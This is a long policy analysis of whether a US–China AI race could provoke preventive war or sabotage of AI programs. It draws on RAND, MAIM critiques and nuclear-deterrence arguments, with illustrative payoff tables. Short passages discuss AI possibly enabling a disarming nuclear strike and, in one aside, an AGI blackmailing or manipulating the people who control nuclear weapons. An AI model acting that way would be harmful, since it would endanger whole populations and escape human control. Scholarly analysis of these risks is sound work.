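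Crisis management is less dependable. When the Soviet Union and China began border talks in 1969 after months of threats, neither expected the other to become unbeatable while they talked. A country that is behind in AI might fear that its rival would, and suspect it of negotiating to gain time. The other safeguards mostly address dangers other than deliberate attack. Human oversight can stop an AI system from starting a conflict by accident or giving reckless advice, but it does little to stop leaders who have decided to attack.

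Disbelief may be another reason for restraint today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss the idea of a decisive AI advantage as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence. This lowers the risk of preventive war, but only until the evidence becomes convincing.

The same paper warns that leaders might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It calls this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The comparison has limits, because Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some advisers wanted, and the crisis ended in a negotiated settlement.

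According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to act early especially strong. It could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

So the RAND case for restraint is strongest against a major war between nuclear powers and weaker against covert sabotage.

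### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Critics of MAIM often begin with its resemblance to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive, and its retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons are also unlikely to escape their owner's control, and both sides understand all of this.

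Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of these conditions: the clear line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding. They consider the other three doubtful.

Defenders of MAIM replied in comments under the article, including one writing as a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Another conceded that MAD is much more stable than MAIM but thought the critics had exaggerated how hard it would be to make MAIM work.

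The comparison with MAD mainly shows that the threat of sabotage may deter poorly, not that states will refrain from sabotage. If leading states ignored the threats and lagging states then carried them out, MAIM would have failed as a system of deterrence, but the forecast of attacks would have been correct.

### Disabling a dispersed program

An attack has to work well enough to be worth the risk. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two other RAND researchers, Mueller and Iskander Rehman, had already criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

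One defender replies that frontier projects need enormous concentrations of chips, so a capable state could severely disrupt any current project. If new methods removed that need, states that valued the stability of MAIM might still agree to keep their chips concentrated.

The two sides are partly thinking of different attacks. An attacker trying to cripple a country's entire AI industry might well face hundreds of targets. A laggard that feared one project could concentrate on the facilities that project used, but it would have to identify them first. Even if the attack succeeded, the leader could give the project chips from elsewhere, so the delay might be short.

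How long an attack delays a country depends mostly on how quickly the country can replace what it loses. Suppose a country doubles its computing capacity every year and then loses a fraction f of it in an attack. If new capacity keeps arriving as planned, the country has 2ᵗ − f times its pre-attack capacity after t years, and it regains its pre-attack level when 2ᵗ = 1 + f. If the attack also slows construction, so that capacity doubles each year from the smaller base, the country regains that level when (1 − f) × 2ᵗ = 1.

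| Capacity lost | Recovery if new capacity arrives as planned | Recovery if capacity doubles yearly from the smaller base |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 40 months |

If new capacity arrives as planned, even a complete loss sets the country back only a year, because it would have built as much again in that time. All the figures halve if capacity doubles every six months, and rise if the attacker can also interrupt the supply of chips. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, so a war there could delay recovery for as long as it interrupted supply. China might recover more slowly than the United States from the same proportional loss, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy.

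Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. To set American computing capacity back by six months, an attacker would have to destroy about 41% of it if replacements arrived as planned, or 29% if the attack also slowed construction. Either attack would be very large for such a modest delay. But the calculation treats all capacity as equally useful and leaves out algorithms and skilled staff. An attack that ruined an important training run could cause months of delay while destroying hardly any chips.

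### Missing thresholds

A state that wanted to enforce a limit on AI would need to decide what counted as crossing it. Wildeford and Delaney think the leader could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Mazarr likewise sees no obvious threshold for an attack, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify attacking.

In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author suggests a threshold of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. That process would probably take months, and rivals could notice and disrupt it. States could define other red lines through official and unofficial talks and revise them as the technology changed.

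This is more specific than a warning against "superintelligence", but it does not remove the problem of small steps. A developer could automate a little more of its research each month while keeping a few people nominally in charge, and its rival would have to decide how much human involvement was enough. The rival might still attack without a clear threshold if its leaders became alarmed enough, but the timing would be harder to predict, and the leading developer would find it harder to know when to stop.

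Mazarr also argues that if the leader reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it might be able to block any later attack. Rivals would therefore have to act before the danger was certain. He and his RAND colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each state watched the other with near-paranoid intensity.

That is a good reason not to adopt MAIM as a policy, but it gives little reason to expect restraint, because governments on a hair trigger are more likely to attack, including by mistake. Separately, Mazarr expects calm because he thinks progress will be gradual and uneven enough for leaders to see that no single moment will decide everything. He also cites reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

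### Fear of escalation

Even a laggard that expected its attack to succeed might fear the response. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data center would probably be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

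Skeptics add that governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as unacceptable. That norm has probably weakened now that several states have bombed data centers in wartime, but an attack in peacetime would still break with precedent.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to answer the escalation objection by proposing that states start with covert sabotage and make the later steps clear in advance. This helps if the victim cannot identify the attacker or considers the damage too small to fight over. A victim's threat to use nuclear weapons over a spoiled training run would be hard to believe. But clear warnings make the sabotage harder to deny, since a state that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects becomes the obvious suspect when one fails.

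Whether the laggard attacks depends on both the chance of success and the chance of escalation. In the earlier sabotage example, success restored an even division of the stakes, failure left the laggard with nothing, and escalation caused a loss of 0.9. The table uses these payoffs and a rapid shift with d = 0.95 to show the threshold below which the laggard's expected share of the future (v) must fall before it attacks.

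| Chance that sabotage succeeds | 5% chance of escalation | 10% chance of escalation | 20% chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Attacks if v is below 0.27 | Attacks if v is below 0.22 | Attacks if v is below 0.13 |
| 50% | Attacks if v is below 0.16 | Attacks if v is below 0.12 | Attacks if v is below 0.02 |
| 30% | Attacks if v is below 0.06 | Attacks if v is below 0.01 | Never attacks |

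The skeptics' objections are strongest in combination. A laggard with a 30% chance of success and a 20% chance of escalation does nothing, even if it expects to lose everything. If it can reduce the chance of escalation to 5% and expects to keep almost nothing, it attacks. Doubts about whether sabotage would work therefore do not ensure restraint if leaders also believe they can act quietly and that the rival's lead will be decisive.

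### Resilience as an alternative

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks futile than rely on the threat of them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI industry and wider society against attack. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, which made striking first pointless.

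Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. The later version of Burdette and Demelash's study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to forgo this kind of protection.

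In the table, reducing the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 30% at a 10% risk of escalation lowers the threshold for v from 0.12 to 0.01, which almost eliminates the laggard's reason to attack. But protecting a large industry could take years, and a laggard that saw its rival's data centers becoming harder to disable might attack before the work was finished. Mazarr's proposed promises would do little by themselves to prevent this, since he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to suffice.

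## Would an AI lead be more decisive and lasting than past power shifts?

Analysts who set the historical record aside think an AI lead would differ from past power shifts. They expect it to be large enough to leave the laggard at the leader's mercy, too fast for the laggard to respond to, and impossible to reverse. Past shifts usually lacked at least one of these features. German leaders in 1914 expected Russia to overtake Germany over several years, and the American nuclear monopoly began suddenly but lasted only four years.

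The size, speed and permanence of a power shift each affect the attack inequality. A larger shift lowers v, the laggard's expected share of the future, and a faster one raises d, the weight of that future. A permanent shift keeps v low because the laggard cannot expect to recover. If the shift is small, slow or temporary, the laggard has less reason to attack.

### How a small lead could grow

The case for a fast shift starts with AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems began rapidly improving their successors. In those months the leader might go from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise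 expects a flywheel effect, in which the country with the stronger AI improves it faster and so extends its lead.

Pimpale also notes that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. If experiments took up a fifth of a project's time, eliminating all the other work would make the project only five times faster. Many AI experiments run on computers, so this limit may not slow AI research much. It slows weapons development much more, because weapons need factories and test ranges. A country could therefore be far ahead in AI for some time before it was far ahead in usable weapons.

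This delay is central to Mazarr's case for gradual change. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and arrive in some fields well before others. Scientists would have to validate new discoveries, and manufacturers would have to turn them into products. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains.

Progress so far fits his description fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. But this trend is weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do most AI research.

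Faster economic growth could also widen a lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work. Such an economy could spend its output on more workers, which would produce still more output, so its growth would accelerate. Forethought, a research institute, models this with an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

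Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1, its rival starts with 0.8, and k is 0.1, so that the leader initially grows by about 10% a year. After nine years the leader's output is 10 and its rival's is 2.9. The leader started 25% larger than its rival and is now 3.5 times as large. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the leader would still be 25% larger.

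The model leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, although it and its allies together have more than half.

Copying is a more serious problem for the argument. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Otherwise, American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and German factories, for example, would use them to build advanced machines in Germany. A reader objects in a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that leaks and espionage happen at human speed, so they might not help a rival much if the leader's research moved much faster.

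Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate this much, as Forethought acknowledges. In a RAND simulation, embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. At that rate, over 20 years, the economy of a country that used agents would roughly double relative to that of a country that did not. Some past shifts were faster. Between 1933 and 1937, Germany's defense spending quadrupled relative to that of Britain and France.

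### How far behind China is now

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed models. Several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that sounds much smaller, a performance gap of 2.7%.

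The size of a gap in months depends on how researchers measure it. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leading model's score exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the lagging model with the frontier model scoring just above it, the one scoring just below it, or a smooth trend line.

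Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored nearly 8 points higher. Measured against GPT-5.5 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was almost seven months behind, at 14 points a year.

These figures don't show whether the lead could widen, because a fixed gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. If AI research progressed ten times faster, the same seven months would equal about 82 points, more than twice the advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

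The gap in months could also change. Pimpale suspects that rival labs are close largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments might stop if they came to treat AI as a national security matter. But slower progress could help China, which has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centers. And if China remained seven months behind, its research would speed up seven months after America's did. The United States would then have an enormous lead for a short time, and would have to use it quickly for it to matter.

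### Why Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require the leader to make a very rapid leap in capability and to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Fearon doubts that AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, could defeat those deterrents.

He starts with North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its ability to destroy a few cities makes it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made one country vastly richer than its rivals, it would still have no safe way to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

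Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may bid higher if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly calls nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states. Horowitz (2026) also expects AI's effect on stability to depend fundamentally on whether states can still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

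To escape this situation, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Fearon does not see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success without such rehearsals. The defender could also use decoys, disconnect its weapons from outside networks, and move them at random.

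He thinks a perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that lost confidence in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could hide in large inland lakes.

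Fearon concedes he has no good answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, but he considers mind control on that scale fanciful. He also accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces until their owners adapted, and that adapting could be dangerous. Armies with better AI might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear-armed state. So a laggard whose deterrent still worked could lose a lot, but its v would be well above zero.

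His argument is weakest if change is too fast for the defender to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate. A thought experiment published by OpenAI imagines that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. Sensing would then advance by a century's worth of ordinary research by 2040, before the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. The factor of ten is an assumption, but submarines take so long to replace that even a smaller acceleration could cause trouble.

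### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that an AI lead could be more decisive and lasting than past power shifts. The argument does not require superintelligence. Pimpale thinks the obstacles to a disarming strike have mostly been financial, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

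The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites might find submarines up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which might make political leaders more willing to order a strike. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to launch.

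The cost estimate is doubtful. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so interceptors would have to become at least ten times cheaper to cost no more than the missiles they stop. As evidence that AI could cut costs, he cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. Even if AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from materials, parts and factory work. Pimpale expects parts to become much cheaper, since a $100,000 navigation sensor may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

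Reliability is another difficulty. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two argue that even a 95% effective first strike would not be good enough, because the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do unacceptable damage. Pimpale relies on missile defense to intercept the surviving missiles. The table shows how good that defense would have to be if the rival began with 300 single-warhead missiles and each interception succeeded or failed independently.

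| Missiles that survive the first strike | Chance that none gets through if the defense stops 90% | Chance that none gets through if the defense stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (5%) | 21% | 86% |
| 3 (1%) | 73% | 97% |

Even in the best case, the attacker would run a 3% risk of losing a city. The true risk would probably be higher, because interceptors that share a design flaw would tend to fail together. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, notes that an attacker could not test a first strike on the real target, so it might not know which row of the table applied. The current US system has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of success, according to Pimpale.

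Timing may be the biggest problem. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build all this. A rival seven months behind would have equally good AI for most of that period and could use it to build countermeasures. The plan therefore requires a lead of years, or one that keeps growing. The rival would probably also notice tens of thousands of new satellites, although Pimpale suggests that the leader might disguise some weapons as a space data center.

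If Pimpale is right about the danger, the laggard would have both a reason and the time to attack during the years of construction. He lists sabotaging training runs and disrupting supply chains among its options, but warns that these would work only before the leader had trained the AI systems it needed.

### Why one estimate is above 50% and another below 10%

Delaney bases the estimate of more than 50% on three ways sole possession of superintelligence could prove decisive: the country might outgrow the rest of the world, invent powerful new weapons, or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate. The reader who put the chance below 10% did so mainly because retaliation is so hard to rule out, but also expected defenses against drone swarms and doubted that AI would easily surpass the best human hackers.

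Much of the gap could come from whether the leader needs one of several things or all of them. If there are three, each with an independent 45% chance, the leader succeeds 83% of the time when any one is enough (1 − 0.55³) and 9% of the time when it needs all three (0.45³). Delaney's list suggests any one might be enough. Anyone who thinks the leader must find the submarines, destroy the other weapons and intercept whatever survives will get a much lower estimate, even with the same confidence in AI at each step.

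An AI lead might be decisive against some rivals but not others. A country that outgrew the rest of the world could dominate trade and impose its will on non-nuclear states. If Fearon is right, it still could not force a nuclear-armed rival to accept terms that threatened the rival's survival.

Forecasters may also have different AI capabilities in mind. The reader's doubt about hacking looks weaker now that Anthropic's Mythos model, which Pimpale cites, has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. But Lawfare notes that America's nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though an attacker might target the systems that transmit launch orders. It also warns against assuming that an AI could do anything, however difficult.

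The lower estimate seems better supported for a lead of several months, because the leader would have little time to build what it needed before its rival caught up. The higher estimate is more plausible if a country had superintelligence to itself for many years. Delaney assumes sole possession but does not specify how long it would last.

### Permanent and temporary losses

How long a lead lasts can determine whether an attack makes sense. Suppose the laggard has an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5) and would lose 0.2 by fighting, so attacking is worth 0.30. Suppose also that the shift is rapid (d = 0.95). If the laggard would permanently lose everything after the shift (v = 0), waiting is worth only the 0.05 that its rival can concede now, so the laggard does much better by attacking.

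Now suppose the laggard loses everything for ten periods, then regains parity and half the stakes. If each period counts for 5% less than the one before, v is about 0.30 (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰). Waiting is then worth about 0.33, slightly more than attacking, so the laggard prefers to wait even though the leader's advantage is just as large and arrives just as quickly as before.

A real laggard would not know whether its loss was permanent. The last column of the table shows how likely a permanent loss must be before the laggard should attack.

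| Parity returns after | Value of waiting | Better choice | Chance of permanent loss that would justify attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 0.42 | Wait | Above 32% |
| 10 periods | 0.33 | Wait | Above 12% |
| 20 periods | 0.22 | Attack | Any |
| Never | 0.05 | Attack | Any |

If the laggard expects to recover after ten periods, a 12% chance that it never will is enough to make it attack. With a higher attack cost of 0.3, that threshold rises to 47%.

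There are reasons to think countries that fall behind in AI could recover. Patell and Guest suggest that America's rivals might expect to catch up eventually, or to gain some other strategic advantage. The spread of technology would help them catch up, and Forethought considers it the main obstacle to a leader outgrowing the rest of the world.

On the other side, Forethought suggests that a dominant country could secure its position by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. More immediately, the leader could use a temporary advantage to prevent the laggard from recovering. If it could disarm the laggard for even a few months, it could also shut down the laggard's AI program and replace its government. A laggard that expected to regain parity in ten periods would therefore also have to consider whether the leader would stop it from catching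 up.

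## Would leaders recognize a decisive lead in time?

A laggard's leaders will decide whether to attack based on what they believe about the rival's lead, and they may be wrong. They may start a conflict over a danger that doesn't exist if they overestimate the lead, or hold back until it is too late if they underestimate it. The CIA expected the first Soviet nuclear test about four years later than it happened, so an American president who had planned to attack at the last moment would have missed the chance.

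To attack in order to stop a decisive strategic advantage, a laggard's leaders would need to believe four things:

- such an advantage is possible
- the rival is close to getting it
- the rival would use it against them
- there is still time to stop it

The first three items follow Patell and Guest, who point out that America's adversaries might not be certain of any of them. The list overlaps with the case Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, but the rival's progress is a separate question here because leaders could easily misjudge it.

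Mazarr notes that a laggard could also attack without holding the third belief if it feared that superintelligence threatened all of humanity.

### How sure the laggard has to be

Doubts about each belief can add up. In the earlier sabotage example, with a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of escalation, the laggard attacked if it expected to keep less than about 0.12 of the future stakes by waiting. Suppose it would keep nothing if the leader gained a decisive advantage and used it, and 0.4 otherwise. Suppose also that a failed attack would turn the leader against it and leave it with nothing. The laggard then attacks only if it thinks the chance of the leader gaining and using such an advantage is above about 71%.

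The table multiplies the first three beliefs, each conditional on the ones before it, and assumes there is still time to act.

| Advantage is possible | Rival will get it | Rival would use it | Chance of all three | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | Attack |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% | Wait |
| 70% | 90% | 100% | 63% | Wait |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | Attack |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% | Wait |

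If the laggard is 90% sure of each belief, a ten-point fall in the third is enough to prevent an attack. If it is certain of the first two, the leader has to create much more doubt about the third. A laggard that sees only a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible waits even if it is certain that its rival would be ruthless. These invented numbers illustrate why Patell and Guest think reassurance would be more practical when the adversary is uncertain.

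The fourth belief can prevent an attack in two ways. Leaders who think they have years can wait for better information, and leaders who think they are too late have nothing to gain by attacking. The danger of an attack is greatest when leaders think they have little time left to act.

### Can the leader weaken the third belief?

Patell and Guest write that a laggard fears "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten the laggard's survival. They consider several ways the United States could show that it would not do this.

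A gesture of goodwill would do little to reassure rivals, even if it required a large sacrifice. A government that secretly wanted to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained government would, because it could dominate them later. It would therefore make the same sacrifice, and rivals would learn nothing about its intentions.

Public promises are somewhat better because breaking one damages a state's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments might have little power to punish a country with a decisive advantage. The United States could instead put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. To deter an aggressive government, though, those assets would have to be worth more to it than dominating its rivals, and AI-driven growth could make even a huge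 sum seem small.

A more ambitious approach is to build AI systems that are unable to help one country dominate another, or that refuse to do so. Developers don't yet know how to make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check the known systems and rule out a secret one without these limits. Even then, a limited system might help build a successor without limits, or produce research that people could turn into weapons.

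Patell and Guest suggest a weaker version for the near term, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. They think several such measures together might reassure a rival, but probably not one convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Reassurance is therefore most likely to work early, while the laggard still doubts the first two beliefs.

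Diplomacy could support these measures. A government can give private assurances it doesn't mean, so rivals have little reason to trust them. But regular meetings would give a rival repeated chances to notice if American aims were changing, and would help American officials learn whether the rival believed them.

### What officials have said

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both governments had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange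 was due by November.

The two names are weak evidence that American leaders take superintelligence more seriously than Chinese leaders do. Chinese officials who feared an American breakthrough might avoid the word to hide their alarm, and officials who thought the idea was fanciful might accept the word to please Washington. The incident channel is more relevant to the forecast, because it could let one government ask about a suspicious event before acting on it.

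The talks build on a modest agreement the two countries' leaders reached in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), which notes this agreement, also describes each side's view of the other's intentions as extremely negative. This suggests that the third belief may be the easiest for both governments to accept.

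American policy fits the first belief fairly well. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, which is critical of that policy, cites the White House's AI Action Plan and argues that Washington assumes it is in a decisive race, much like the one for the atomic bomb. But officials can have other reasons to talk this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race partly to win government contracts and avoid regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who calls it an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China helps get almost anything done.

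There is less public evidence about Chinese leaders. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which a government could want for economic reasons alone. Transformer reports evidence that the American account of an AI race misrepresents China's priorities. The Cipher Brief's critic describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on price and wide adoption, often with models that are just good enough. If Chinese leaders see AI the same way, they may doubt that being first would be decisive. But companies have to earn money, so their business strategies are weak evidence of what the government fears.

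Chinese specialists also discuss the dangers of AI in public. In one article, Tsinghua CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind and argues that China and the United States should hold high-level talks on AI safety. It emphasizes cross-border risks, such as AI-enabled cyber operations and disinformation, and says little about one country dominating another. However, the center does not speak for the government, and an article calling for cooperation is an unlikely place to discuss sabotage.

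This evidence neither confirms nor contradicts Delaney's 70% estimate of the chance that China expects to lose its independence or its standing as a great power. Chinese leaders could be privately alarmed or could have hardly considered the possibility, and the evidence would be consistent with either.

### What a rival can see

Even leaders who accepted a decisive advantage was possible would have trouble telling how close a rival was to gaining one. Satellites can show a data center but not the algorithms inside it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much as the chips and buildings that outsiders can count.

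An analyst who relied only on visible evidence such as chip counts would have underestimated the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

Leaders could also mistakenly conclude that a rival is gaining a decisive lead. In AI Frontiers' example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage could then start a conflict over an ordinary commercial project.

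As the laggard, China probably has the easier intelligence task. AI Frontiers describes security at American and allied laboratories as shockingly lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can surveil its citizens with few restrictions. But at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, so China would need to follow many projects. It could also fall for disinformation, since a developer that feared sabotage would have reason to understate its progress.

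Spying can also make a conflict more likely. A developer that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder wants to assess its progress, steal its model or sabotage it. Even an intruder with full access to a model might struggle to estimate how soon it would lead to a decisive military advantage, because the model's developers may not know either.

False alarms could be common. Suppose Chinese intelligence thinks there is a 5% chance that an American project is within a year of a decisive lead. It then sees a warning sign that appears 80% of the time when a project is that close and 20% of the time when it isn't. The sign should raise its estimate to only about 17%, so there is still about an 83% chance that the alarm is false.

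| Independent warning signs | Chance that the project is within a year of a decisive lead |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One | 17% |
| Two | 46% |
| Three | 77% |

After one sign, there is still an 83% chance that the project is not that close. Several signs would be more convincing if they came from unrelated sources, such as a recruited engineer and a stolen test result. Satellite images of three new data centers would add much less, because one construction boom could explain them all. Leaders who treated each image as independent evidence would become too confident.

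In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger warns that countries may act unpredictably because so much depends on what they expect to happen. He adds that some of their fears about AGI may be self-induced.

Better inspections could help, but the leader's own government may not know enough to prove what its companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this problem in two stages. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. RAND finds that a state without good oversight at home can't show its rival that it is keeping the agreement.

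Verification also deters cheating less as AGI appears to get closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating, its rival has a 50% chance of catching it, and it then loses 1 in each remaining period as punishment. The expected punishment is half the number of remaining periods, so the state benefits from cheating once fewer than six remain. A mistaken belief that AGI is near could therefore break an agreement that would otherwise have lasted. RAND suggests linking what each country receives after AGI arrives to how it behaved beforehand, since that penalty would still matter in the last few periods.

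### When to attack a suspected program

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modeled a similar problem in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). One state can invest in nuclear weapons while another watches its efforts and progress through imperfect intelligence. The second state tolerates a program that seems far from success, because an attack would bring losses and may never become necessary. If the program seems close to success and the two sides have not made a deal, an attack can become worthwhile.

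Since a state decides whether to attack based on an estimate, it can attack a program that is far from success or doesn't exist. Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, American officials said Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but inspectors later found that it wasn't.

In a simplified model, suppose waiting a year is worth 0.06 to the watching state, because it postpones the losses from an attack and may reveal that none is needed. If the rival finishes a bomb during that year, the watching state ends up 0.6 worse off than if it had attacked. It should attack when the chance of completion within the year is above 10% (0.06 ÷ 0.6). If it isn't sure the program exists, it needs stronger evidence of rapid progress.

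| Confidence that the program exists | Attacks if the yearly chance of completion, given that it exists, is |
|---|---|
| 100% | Above 10% |
| 50% | Above 20% |
| 20% | Above 50% |
| 5% | Never attacks |

With the same payoffs, the Chinese leaders in the warning-signs example would attack after a single sign, since 17% is above the 10% threshold. The project they attacked would usually not be close to a decisive lead. Attacking would still be rational given what they knew, so better judgment alone would not prevent the mistake.

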